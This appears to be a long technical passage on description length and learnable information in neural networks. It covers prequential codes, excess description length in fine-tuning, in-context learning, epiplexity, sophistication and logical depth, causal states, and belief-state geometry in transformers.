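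The poor variational result surprised Blier and Ollivier because variational training minimises its own code length directly. They suggest three possible causes. The optimisation may be imperfect. Independent bell curves for the weights may be a poor fit for the true range of acceptable settings, which would be consistent with the problem of weights that can only vary together. Even the exact Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates, may be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the choice of prior explains much, since several priors gave similar results.

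Classical theory gave no reason to expect such a difference. Under strong assumptions, including a regular model, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have a redundancy of about (d/2) log₂ n bits for d weights and n labels. For a million weights and 50,000 labels, that is about 7.8 million bits, far more than the 45,300 bits of the entire prequential code. Deep networks do not meet these assumptions, and Blier and Ollivier's training procedure used techniques that limit overfitting, such as early stopping, rather than only looking for the weights that fit the labels best.

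Blier and Ollivier show by a counting argument that any code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 21 bits in total on random labels. Successful compression is therefore evidence of a real relation between inputs and labels. The best CIFAR-10 code saves 2.6 of the 3.32 bits per label, and on average such a saving cannot exceed the mutual information between photograph and label.

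### The cost of a slow start

The total length of a prequential code includes the bits used for the earliest labels, however well the network predicts later ones. After training on a handful of examples, a large network can be confidently wrong, and a label to which it gives a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10 bits to encode. On CIFAR-10, the best of Blier and Ollivier's networks encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its cumulative code length fell below the uniform total only after 5,000. This delay is called the catch-up phenomenon.

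Switching between predictors reduces the description length. For each block, the sender uses whichever predictor encodes it best and tells the receiver which one. Blier and Ollivier switched between a uniform predictor, a small network and a large network trained in two ways. Identifying one of these four predictors takes 2 bits per block, or 26 bits for the 13 blocks after the first, and switching saved 10.7 kilobits on CIFAR-10. Switching between copies of a single network trained for different numbers of passes through the data did almost as well, with a description length of 34.9 kilobits.

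The early losses also contain information that final accuracy does not. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue and used the red digit as the label. They trained networks on the red channel alone, on red and green, or on all three. With 100,000 examples, the accuracy of the fully trained networks did not clearly favor any of them, but the prequential code for the red-only network was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter than the others. This difference built up over roughly the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits. After that, the losses were almost the same.

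These early code lengths matter less as the data grow, so the predictor with the shortest total code can change, as it does with two-part codes. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used prequential coding to estimate the description lengths of competing predictors on a set of coloured digits, some relying on a simple but unreliable colour cue and others on the digit's shape. They report that trained networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as the predictor with the shortest total code did.

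### Effects of the training procedure

The prequential code length depends on the data, the network and the training procedure. It is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the labels, and a better training procedure can lower it. Bornschein and colleagues obtained much shorter codes than earlier work had on the same kinds of image data.

Larger blocks usually lengthen the code, because the network goes longer without learning from the labels already encoded. In the example with 1,000 labels, the last block has 600 labels at 0.8 bits each. If retraining after the first 200 of them lowered the loss on the other 400 to 0.75 bits each, the code would be 20 bits shorter. The regret and the EDL would also fall by 20 bits, even though the final network would be the same. But retraining after every CIFAR-10 label would take more than a billion example presentations, even with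 one pass per retraining. Blier and Ollivier retrained at 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 labels, which comes to about 82,000 presentations per pass.

Continuing from the previous weights, called a warm start, can save computation, but networks trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it often generalise less well than networks trained on all of it from scratch. This happens even when both parts come from the same source. One remedy is to shrink the weights and add some noise before each new block.

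Bornschein and colleagues instead trained continuously. They recorded the loss on each small batch of new examples, then trained on that batch and on examples from earlier in the sequence. To avoid loading all the data into memory, they used several pointers that read the stored data in order and jumped back to the start at random, which gave every past example roughly the same chance of being repeated. After scoring each new batch, they also used it to adjust a single number that controls how confident the network's predictions are. They ran 250 random configurations per method, or 100 on the large ImageNet dataset. For the same amount of computation, continuous training generally gave the shortest codes, although block-wise training could do better on CIFAR-100 with large compute budgets.

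Most of these runs used the AdamW optimiser, but control runs suggested that the results also hold for two others. Donoway and colleagues point out that the learning rate can have opposite effects on the two parts of the EDL. A high rate may give a lower final test loss but worse predictions during training. Comparing datasets or models by regret or EDL therefore requires using the same training procedure for all of them, or testing separately how much the procedure matters.

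The description length also depends on the order of the data. Laplace's rule is an exception, since the eight flips take 6.17 bits wherever the tail falls. But a network trained on all the ships before the first frog would assign a very low probability to each new class when it appeared. Random shuffling leaves some variation between runs but does not change the average. Donoway and colleagues recommend either using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

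### Excess description length and fine-tuning

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to study fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. Fine-tuning may teach the model something new, or it may elicit an ability that the model already had but did not show. Both can produce the same improvement from poor to good performance.

Suppose two models both start at 3.32 bits per label and finish at 0.7. The first drops to 0.7 after 20 labels, so its EDL is 20 × 2.62, or about 52 bits. The second follows the staircase described above and has an EDL of 552 bits. Neither figure includes what the models learned in pretraining, because the calculation starts from the pretrained weights, which sender and receiver share.

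The paper proves that EDL cannot be negative on average if the examples are independent and no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Training for too long can violate the second condition. For example, a network that has memorised random labels may make confident wrong predictions on new inputs. Its test loss is then higher than that of uniform guessing, and its EDL can be negative. The paper's result that random labels have an average EDL of exactly zero therefore requires the final predictions to stay close to uniform.

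Another theorem compares EDL with surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021. Surplus description length subtracts the lowest loss that any weights of the network could achieve, which is usually unknown. If that were 0.5 bits in the example, the surplus description length would be 752 bits, against an EDL of 552. The difference per example approaches zero as the number of examples grows, provided training approaches the lowest possible loss, but the total difference can still increase. If the test loss after n examples is 1/√n bits above the lowest possible loss, the measures differ by 1,000 bits at a million examples.

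The theorem on generalisation splits the expected improvement in loss on new data into two parts:

initial loss − final loss = (initial loss − average loss during training) + EDL/n.

In the example, the total improvement of 2.62 bits is 2.07 plus 0.55. Under the assumptions of Donoway and colleagues, the first part cannot be negative, so EDL/n is a lower bound on the total improvement, although they describe EDL as an upper bound on the improvement from training. A model that learns the task very quickly can improve a great deal with a small EDL per example, which is why the measure can separate elicitation from teaching.

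Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to show what different EDL curves might mean. A rule that saves 1 bit on 5% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits, so EDL gives little weight to rare skills. If a task requires 50 separate facts and each example shows one at random, it takes an average of about 225 examples to see them all. EDL per example can then rise as the model comes close to covering the whole task. The format of an answer, such as always beginning with "The answer is", is quick to learn and can produce an early change in the curve unrelated to the ability under study. They therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

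Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either quantity, so a yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average about the correct rule. In explaining how one example can unlock an ability, they mistakenly claim that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be as large as the uncertainty about the rule, even when the label has little entropy. A particular label can provide more than 1 bit. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits, but it also takes 10 bits to encode and occurs only once in 1,024 cases. A fine-tuning example for a language model can still contain many bits because its answer may be many tokens long.

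Donoway and colleagues summarise the main results of experiments reported in a companion paper. The experiments used models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families, with between 1 and 14 billion weights, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation but rose at first for teaching. Shuffling the labels at random brought EDL close to zero. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. It extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

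A small EDL alone cannot show that a model already had an ability, since a new task may be easy to learn. The most convincing experiment kept the task the same and changed what the model knew beforehand. When the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication with a particular operator notation, the later task needed 10 to 100 times less information, and its EDL curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. The task's difficulty cannot explain this change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a different method and also supports the idea that elicitation needs little information. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and 100 weights at 32 bits each hold at most 3,200 bits.

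The companion experiments also measured EDL per trainable weight to see when methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, do worse than training the whole model. For elicitation, performance dropped beyond roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight; for teaching, it dropped beyond about 1 bit. A fixed storage capacity per weight would not produce such different thresholds, and Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical basis is an open question.

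### In-context learning as a prequential code

A language model can also produce a prequential code while its weights stay fixed. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, treat the weights as a learning algorithm and the text so far as its training data. The activations after reading that text encode a fitted predictor, which assigns probabilities to the next item. The model then reads the item and updates the activations. The summed next-token loss over the sequence,

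−log₂ p(d₁) − log₂ p(d₂ | d₁) − log₂ p(d₃ | d₁, d₂) − …,

is therefore exactly the prequential code length of the sequence. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make this total small on average over many sequences, so it searches for a learning algorithm that compresses new data well.

They connect this with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. A predictor that only has to fit examples it has already seen can memorise them. Next-token training scores each prediction on an item not yet in the context, so memorising earlier items helps only if they share a pattern with the next one. A simple pattern usually takes few examples to learn, which lowers the loss early and shortens the code.

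Strictly, the code must also describe the learning algorithm, which could otherwise have the data built in. Elmoznino and colleagues deal with this by training on many different tasks, so the algorithm cannot rely on memorising one. The tasks also share the algorithm's description, so a million-bit algorithm used on a million sequences adds only 1 bit per sequence.

One of their test tasks was based on the board game Mastermind. A hidden code has eight digits from 1 to 6, and the reply to each random guess gives the number of digits that are correct and in the right place, and the number that have the right value. There are 6⁸ possible codes, so specifying one takes 20.7 bits. An ideal learner that starts with all codes equally likely needs at most 20.7 bits to encode all the replies, however many guesses it sees, because the hidden code determines every reply. The other two main tasks were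 fitting noisy linear functions and fitting sums of three sine waves.

Elmoznino and colleagues compared next-token training with an objective that only minimised error on examples already in the context, and with ordinary gradient descent on each task. They report that the in-context learners generalised far better than predictors trained to minimise training error alone. They also found that current in-context learners can underfit and can fail on new kinds of task. Summed loss equals code length exactly, but this does not guarantee that a given transformer finds a good learning algorithm.

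For a language model that sees each text only once, the training log contains a second prequential code, which covers the whole training corpus under the changing weights. The estimators of epiplexity start from a similar record, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses code length to score small classifiers trained on hidden states. The code within a single context instead measures how much the model has to learn from that input. For the fresh automaton with a description of 158 bits, an ideal in-context learner would need at most 158 more bits to encode the samples than a predictor that knew the automaton from the start. If the model only had to recognise which of ten memorised automata produced the samples, the limit would be 3.3 bits.

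## Learnable structure and randomness

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both reach their maximum on noise. A million-bit file of coin tosses has a higher value on either measure than an essay, a photograph or a computer program of the same length, although the tosses contain nothing to learn. Measuring how much a network can learn from a dataset therefore requires separating the dataset's structure from its random detail.

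### Sophistication and logical depth

In the 1980s, Moshe Koppel proposed sophistication, a measure of the structure in a string. It uses a two-part description of the string. The first part describes a model, which is a finite set of strings that contains the string, and the second gives the string's position in that set. Sophistication is the length of the shortest first part for which the total length is close to the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

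The sophistication of a million coin tosses is close to zero. The set of all million-bit strings takes very few bits to describe, and the sequence's position in that set takes a million more. The sophistication of a million zeros is also close to zero, because the set containing only that string takes very few bits to describe.

Strings with high sophistication exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them. Gregory Chaitin showed that no formal system can prove that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above some fixed constant. Finzi and colleagues explain that the same limit applies to sophistication, and that the constant is often no more than a few thousand bits.

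The logical depth of a string, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is the running time of a near-shortest program that prints it. Consider a list of the best moves in a million chess positions, taken in some fixed order. A program of a few kilobytes could produce it by playing out every possible continuation of every position. The list therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity and low sophistication. But the program would run for far longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows of a fast program of similar length. If none exists, the list is extremely deep. A string of zeros and a record of coin tosses are both shallow, because a near-shortest program prints either one quickly.

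*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) explains a theorem that nevertheless links the two measures. If a string has sophistication m, the fastest of its shortest programs runs for roughly BB(m) steps. BB(m), the busy beaver function, is the longest time that any m-bit program can run before halting. It grows faster than any computable function, so even the chess calculation is short on this scale and corresponds to low sophistication.

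Neither measure limits the observer's computing time. Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication does not work. The model could then be a general-purpose interpreter with a timer, and the rest of the description could be a fast program that outputs the string. The interpreter has the same length for every string, so every string would have about the same low sophistication.

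### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues apply the time limit to probability models instead. Their models are programs that can, within T steps, both calculate the probability of any given dataset and draw a random dataset from the same distribution. For a random dataset X, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average code length of the data under P. The epiplexity of X is S_T(X) = |P*|. The time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]. For data of n bits, their sum is at least the Shannon entropy and at most n plus a constant, because a model that treats all strings as equally likely is always available.

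Suppose the data are 1,000 tokens from one automaton with 8 states, two arrows from each state, and 8 tokens out of a vocabulary of 16. Describing the automaton takes 158 bits, and the tokens then take about 1,003 bits, 3 for the starting state and 1 for each token, for a total of 1,161. A model that only lists the eight tokens in use takes 14 bits, but each token then takes 3 bits, for a total of 3,014. The automaton gives the shorter total, so the epiplexity is about 158 bits, ignoring the fixed length of the code that runs it. With only 30 tokens, the total is 191 bits with the automaton and 104 with the list, so the epiplexity falls to about 14. Epiplexity generally grows with the size of the dataset, because with more data a longer model can save more bits than it adds.

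Pseudorandom data have almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a cryptographic generator stretches a short seed to n bits, then for any polynomial time limit

H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage with which a fast algorithm can tell the output from random bits. The proof turns any successful model into such an algorithm. On truly random bits, a model can save t bits or more with a probability of at most 2^(−t). If it saved that much noticeably more often on the generator's output, checking the code length would reveal which strings came from the generator. So almost all n bits belong to the time-bounded entropy, which leaves almost none for the model.

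The table compares the measures on strings of a million bits. The values for the generator assume that it is secure.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Logical depth | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | very low | very low | shallow | very low | very low |
| Coin tosses | about 1,000,000 bits | very low | shallow | very low | about 1,000,000 bits |
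| Generator output, 256-bit seed | 256 bits plus the generator's code | low | shallow | very low | about 1,000,000 bits |

Finzi and colleagues can prove much less about data with high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some distributions grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits of data, that is on the order of 20 bits. The evidence for higher epiplexity comes from trained networks.

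### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and using it to encode a dataset of M tokens takes another 2NM. For each compute budget, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description.

The simpler estimate of the model's length is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. This area is the regret of the prequential code. When the network sees each example only once, the final loss is measured on new data, so the estimate has the same form as the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues. The estimate is small for both random and very simple data.

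This estimate is not a rigorous description length. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound. The argument for subtracting them also fails under a time limit, so there may be no program of the estimated length that runs fast enough.

A more rigorous estimate uses two networks, a teacher trained on real data and a student trained on samples from the teacher. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sender could transmit the student. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student and share a random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student's distribution. The sender uses the teacher to choose a batch, with a rule that makes the choice equivalent to a random sample from the teacher, and transmits only the batch's number. Both then train their copies on that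 batch and repeat the process, so the receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data.

The code length of the student is approximately

KL(Q₀‖P₀) + KL(Q₁‖P₁) + … + KL(Qₙ₋₁‖Pₙ₋₁),

where Qᵢ is the teacher and Pᵢ the student at step i. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens equal probability, while the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4. The divergence is 0.19 bits, whereas encoding a particular token with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit. When teacher and student agree, the divergence is zero, however random the text is. A batch of a million such tokens takes about 189,000 bits, plus an overhead of at most about 40.

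Choosing a batch this way would require on the order of 2^KL candidates, so researchers sample from the teacher directly and add up the divergences without transmitting anything. According to Finzi and colleagues, this typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, because it resembles using the finished network as the teacher from the start. The two estimates correlate well across the tested datasets, especially among similar ones, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

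### Deterministic processing

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three conflicts between classical information theory and machine learning practice. One conflict concerns data produced by a fixed rule. Applying a function to data cannot increase its Shannon entropy, and can increase its Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the function's program. AlphaZero's networks store megabytes of weights and play chess at a superhuman level, but by these measures the program learned almost nothing from playing against itself, because the rules and the training algorithm are short.

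The classical argument relies on describing f(x) by describing x and then running f. A predictor has to assign a probability to f(x) without knowing x, which may require working backwards from f(x) to x. With unlimited time, it could try every x. With limited time, it may fail, and a short program can then produce data that contain new information for the predictor. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator turns a k-bit seed into a longer n-bit output whose time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits.

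Limited time can also prevent an observer from running f forwards. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so a rule takes 8 bits to state. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, given the starting row, and estimated both quantities for a dataset of 100 million tokens. Given the starting row and the rule, the classical entropy of the final row is zero.

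Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the loss quickly reached its minimum, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, the transformers made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three programs had almost the same length and running time, but the first produced simple data, the second apparent noise, and the third learnable structure.

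### The order of the data

Shannon entropy does not depend on the order in which variables are predicted. Encoding X and then Y given X takes the same number of bits on average as encoding Y and then X given Y. Language models, however, compress English better from left to right than in reverse.

The number of bits a fast model needs to predict two variables can depend on which it predicts first, if one direction is hard to compute. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute but hard to undo. X and Y each take about n bits on their own. Once X is known, predicting Y takes almost no further bits. If a fast model could predict X from Y in only c log₂ n bits on average, sampling from it would recover X with probability at least 1/n^c. By the definition of a one-way function, no fast model can do this for any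 constant c once n is large enough. Predicting Y first and then X therefore takes more than c log₂ n extra bits. An experiment with 8 steps of rule 30, which many researchers believe to be one-way, gave a similar result. A transformer reached the Shannon entropy in the forward direction but remained above it in reverse.

Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 160 million weights on records of chess games, using up to about 5 billion tokens. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final board, which can be computed by applying the moves in order. The other listed the board first, so predicting the moves required inferring how the game might have reached that board. The board-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but the difference disappeared at small compute budgets.

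They then fine-tuned models from both versions on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples of each. The board-first model did about as well as the other on chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead. They attribute this advantage to a richer representation of the board. The format may also have helped, because examples in the second task began with a board, as the board-first training data did.

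### Learning more than the generator contains

The average loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the process that produced the data, but the model can need more structure than that process, because generating data and predicting them can require different computations. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to work from the clues to the murderer. A short program with unlimited time can try every possible murderer, but a reader with limited time needs methods of inference that the writer never used.

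One experiment ran rule 30 for 4 steps on 32 cells and hid up to 5 cells of the starting row. With h cells hidden, the loss converged to h bits, as expected for 2^h equally likely possibilities. The compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, and epiplexity also grew.

Another experiment used random Markov chains, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one. Each input contained part of a new table of probabilities for 8 symbols, followed by 512 symbols generated from the full table. The trained model read the available probabilities from the table and estimated the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when the model needed both methods than when the table was complete or entirely missing. The program that generated the sequences looked up every probability in the full table, so it never had to estimate any.

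The same is true of the automaton test case. The 158 bits that specify each new automaton add to the time-bounded entropy, while the epiplexity measures only the general method for inferring automata. More complex automata need not raise the epiplexity if the same method still works. Epiplexity is also a single value for a whole dataset, so it cannot measure how much a trained network computes on a particular sequence.

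Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that generated the data.

### Text, images and transfer

They also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images (one figure caption gives 1 billion), with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, chess came second and images had the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact brightness of pixels. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three.

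With 5 billion tokens per dataset, Qiu and colleagues found a ranking consistent with that of Finzi and colleagues. Random and repeating strings yielded very little learnable information, images considerably more, and text the most. The two papers share three authors, so this is not independent confirmation. Matching datasets by token count is also somewhat arbitrary, since a token was one character of text or one pixel. When Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens, text still ranked highest, but images had significantly higher epiplexity when encoded with learned visual tokens instead of pixels.

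They suggest that high epiplexity helps explain why training on text transfers to so many other tasks. As further evidence, they cite results from a method that selects the training data whose loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 125 billion tokens chosen this way had higher estimated epiplexity, and did better on other tasks, than one trained on the usual mixture. But the method selects for much the same quantity that the estimate measures, so this one comparison cannot show that epiplexity caused the improvement. They also caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because the learned structure may be irrelevant to it.

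### Dependence on the learner and the compute budget

Epiplexity depends on both the dataset and the observer, so its value should change with what the observer knows and can compute. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that simulated price histories can lose their epiplexity once the learner has the simulator's code. The list of best chess moves has low epiplexity for an observer with time to search every continuation, but an observer without that time may need a much longer model that recognises good positions.

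More compute usually raises the estimate of epiplexity. Using published scaling laws for language models, Finzi and colleagues calculate that at small compute budgets T, epiplexity grows as T^0.19, so ten times the compute raises it by about 55%. But epiplexity can also fall as compute grows. They trained some transformers to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, and others to write out intermediate rows as well. Up to a certain budget, direct prediction gave the shorter description, and its epiplexity rose with compute. Beyond that budget, writing out the intermediate rows gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the transformer had learned the short rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare for natural data.

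The estimates also depend on choices that are not part of the definition. Qiu and colleagues found that the code needed to reach a fixed loss became shorter as the number of weights grew by two orders of magnitude. They attribute this partly to the extra compute. Averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, and occasionally restarting the teacher from the student, also shortened the code without making the student worse. The code never gets shorter during training, even if the student forgets something it learned.

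A poor model can also make the epiplexity estimate too low, because any network gives an upper limit on the total description length but not on the epiplexity. If the data came from an automaton that the network failed to learn, the automaton would be missing from the model and the tokens would appear more random than they are. Comparisons between datasets are therefore safest when the budget and training procedure are the same and the differences are large.

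### Compression progress

A learner choosing what to study needs to predict what further effort will achieve. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as expected future compression progress. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string within r steps falls as r increases, and each drop represents a discovery. The string combines a new object with a compressed record of past experience, so the measure depends on what the learner already knows.

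The main result applies the two-part descriptions used for sophistication to the question of how well past drops predict future ones. Suppose a search has covered all models up to t bits, and the last improvement came from a model of m bits. The probability of another improvement is then about 2^(−(t−m)), so it halves each time t grows by one bit without an improvement.

The proof relies on counting strings. About 2^(k−m) strings have Kolmogorov complexity k and sophistication m. A string with another drop to come has sophistication at least t and a lower final complexity, so these strings are rarer by a factor of roughly 2^(t−m). The time since the last drop matters far more than the size or number of earlier drops.

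The result holds if probability depends only on a string's length, or if strings with short programs are more likely. When the current description is 100 bits longer than the search limit t, another drop is about 99 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, and the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large. If slow programs are also assumed to be less likely, the expected progress is close to zero.

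The formula leaves out a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length, so for a string of a million bits it is uninformative until the search has gone well over 20 bits without progress. Converting it into running times also requires the busy beaver function, which gives times no real computer could reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on short programs in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in the minimal language Brainfuck, with a limit of 100,000 steps. The longer the time since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. The tests did not involve neural networks or natural data.

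A further limitation is that the definition counts the time a program takes to run but not the time needed to find it. A cryptographic generator with its seed is a short, fast program, so the description length of its pseudorandom output drops almost immediately, even though no feasible learner could discover the seed.

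## Memory, storage and transfer of information

A predictor needs memory as well as a model because its next prediction depends on what came before. Computational mechanics, which began as a study of prediction in chaotic systems, measures how many bits of information about the past an optimal predictor must keep. Related measures distinguish the information each part of a system stores from the information the parts pass to one another.

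### Causal states

Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, so distinguishing between them does not improve prediction. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states, and *Information-related complexity* (2013) describes it as the minimum average information needed for optimal prediction. The entropy rate is the average code length per symbol for a predictor given the whole past. The excess entropy is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future.

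The golden mean process, a standard example, emits zeros and ones but never two zeros in a row. After a one, it emits either symbol with equal probability. After a zero, it always emits a one. Only the last symbol affects the future, so the process has two causal states. Half of the ones lead to a zero, and every zero follows a one, so ones are twice as common. The states therefore have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the statistical complexity is

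−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits.

The next symbol is uncertain only after a one, when it takes 1 bit to encode. The entropy rate is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol, the value in Crutchfield and Feldman's *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. A predictor without memory needs 0.918 bits per symbol, so knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the next symbol by 0.252 bits. Once the next symbol is known, the past gives no further information about later ones, so the excess entropy is also 0.252 bits. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives exact values of log₂ 3 − 2/3 for the statistical complexity and log₂ 3 − 4/3 for the excess entropy.

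The predictor thus has to hold 0.918 bits, although the past and the future share only 0.252. The difference is the average uncertainty about the last symbol that remains once the next one is known. If the next symbol is a zero, the last one must have been a one, so no uncertainty remains. If the next symbol is a one, which happens two thirds of the time, the last was equally likely to have been either, and 1 bit remains unknown. The average is therefore 2/3 of a bit. The predictor still needs this information, because the last symbol determines whether a zero can come next. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) calls processes that hide state information from an observer in this way "cryptic".

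The even process has the same state probabilities and entropy rate, but an observer can work out its state from the symbols that follow. Its ones always come in runs of even length, and the causal state is whether the number of ones since the last zero is even or odd. The number of ones remaining before the next zero has the same parity, so counting them identifies the state. The statistical complexity and excess entropy are therefore equal, and *Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (2009) gives both as 0.918 bits. Excess entropy can never exceed statistical complexity, as Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) prove in *Computational Mechanics*.

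| Process | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token repeated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random tokens from 65,536 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Golden mean process | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

Statistical complexity is zero for both repeated and random tokens, as expected, since neither requires any memory. However, like sophistication, it sets no limit on computing time. For the output of a cryptographic generator, it is at most the information needed to specify the seed and the position in the sequence, even though no feasible network could find the seed.

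Excess entropy is also high for copied sequences. When a block of 100 random tokens appears twice, the two copies share about 1,600 bits. Two stretches of output from a fresh automaton with 8 states share at most about 161 bits, of which 158 are for the automaton's code length and 3 are for its current state. These measures describe how much a predictor must remember, which can be a lot even when the prediction requires little computation.

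### Shared information in long texts

The excess entropy of a machine with a finite number of states cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. Natural language appears to have no such limit. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026), the information shared by two adjacent windows of text, each of length C, grows as C^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β were 0.6, doubling both windows would multiply the shared information by about 1.5. A finite-order Markov chain, which predicts each symbol from a fixed number of recent ones, cannot produce such growth.

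Lufkin and colleagues used four open language models with up to 70 billion weights to estimate the information shared by two windows of text. Each model encoded the second window with and without the first as context, and the difference in code length was the estimate. They also measured how much each doubling of the context shortened the code for the same 32 tokens. This gain shrank as a power of the context length, and measurements at different lengths fell on a common curve after rescaling. They conclude that predictive information has a similar structure at every length they measured.

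The difference in code length may not equal the true mutual information, or even bound it. For example, the difference is too large if the model predicts unusually badly without context. Earlier estimates of β were between 0.57 and 0.76 with language models and about 0.95 with file compressors. The growth in mutual information would mean that a perfect predictor of text needs more and more memory as it reads.

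### Belief states in transformers

A hidden Markov model is a machine like the automaton in the test cases, with internal states that an observer cannot see. An observer who knows the machine can keep a probability for each internal state, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)),

where η is the old belief state and T(x) contains the probabilities of moving from each internal state to each other one while emitting x.

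Suppose a machine repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. Before seeing any tokens, an observer considers all three positions in the cycle equally likely. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. The next token has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but in the second case the observer also knows that 0 and then 1 will follow the random bit. An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish between some belief states that give identical next-token predictions.

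In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trained network represents belief states. They trained transformers with four layers, hidden states of 64 numbers and a context of 10 tokens. One data source, Mess3, has three internal states and emits three different tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one internal state. A linear regression from the final layer's hidden state to the correct belief state recovered this fractal.

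The fractal appeared gradually during training. It was still visible when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to only 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. So the regression had not just imposed the expected shape on a large set of numbers.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so it cannot show whether the network represents more than those probabilities. The second source emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It can test this because many of its 36 belief states have the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations matched those between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token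 probabilities. The match appeared only when the regression used all the layers together. Information about later tokens can disappear before the final layer, since that layer only has to predict the next one.

Perfect prediction does not require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or task without one. They did not test how the networks in their experiments update their belief states, or whether the networks use the representations that the researchers found.

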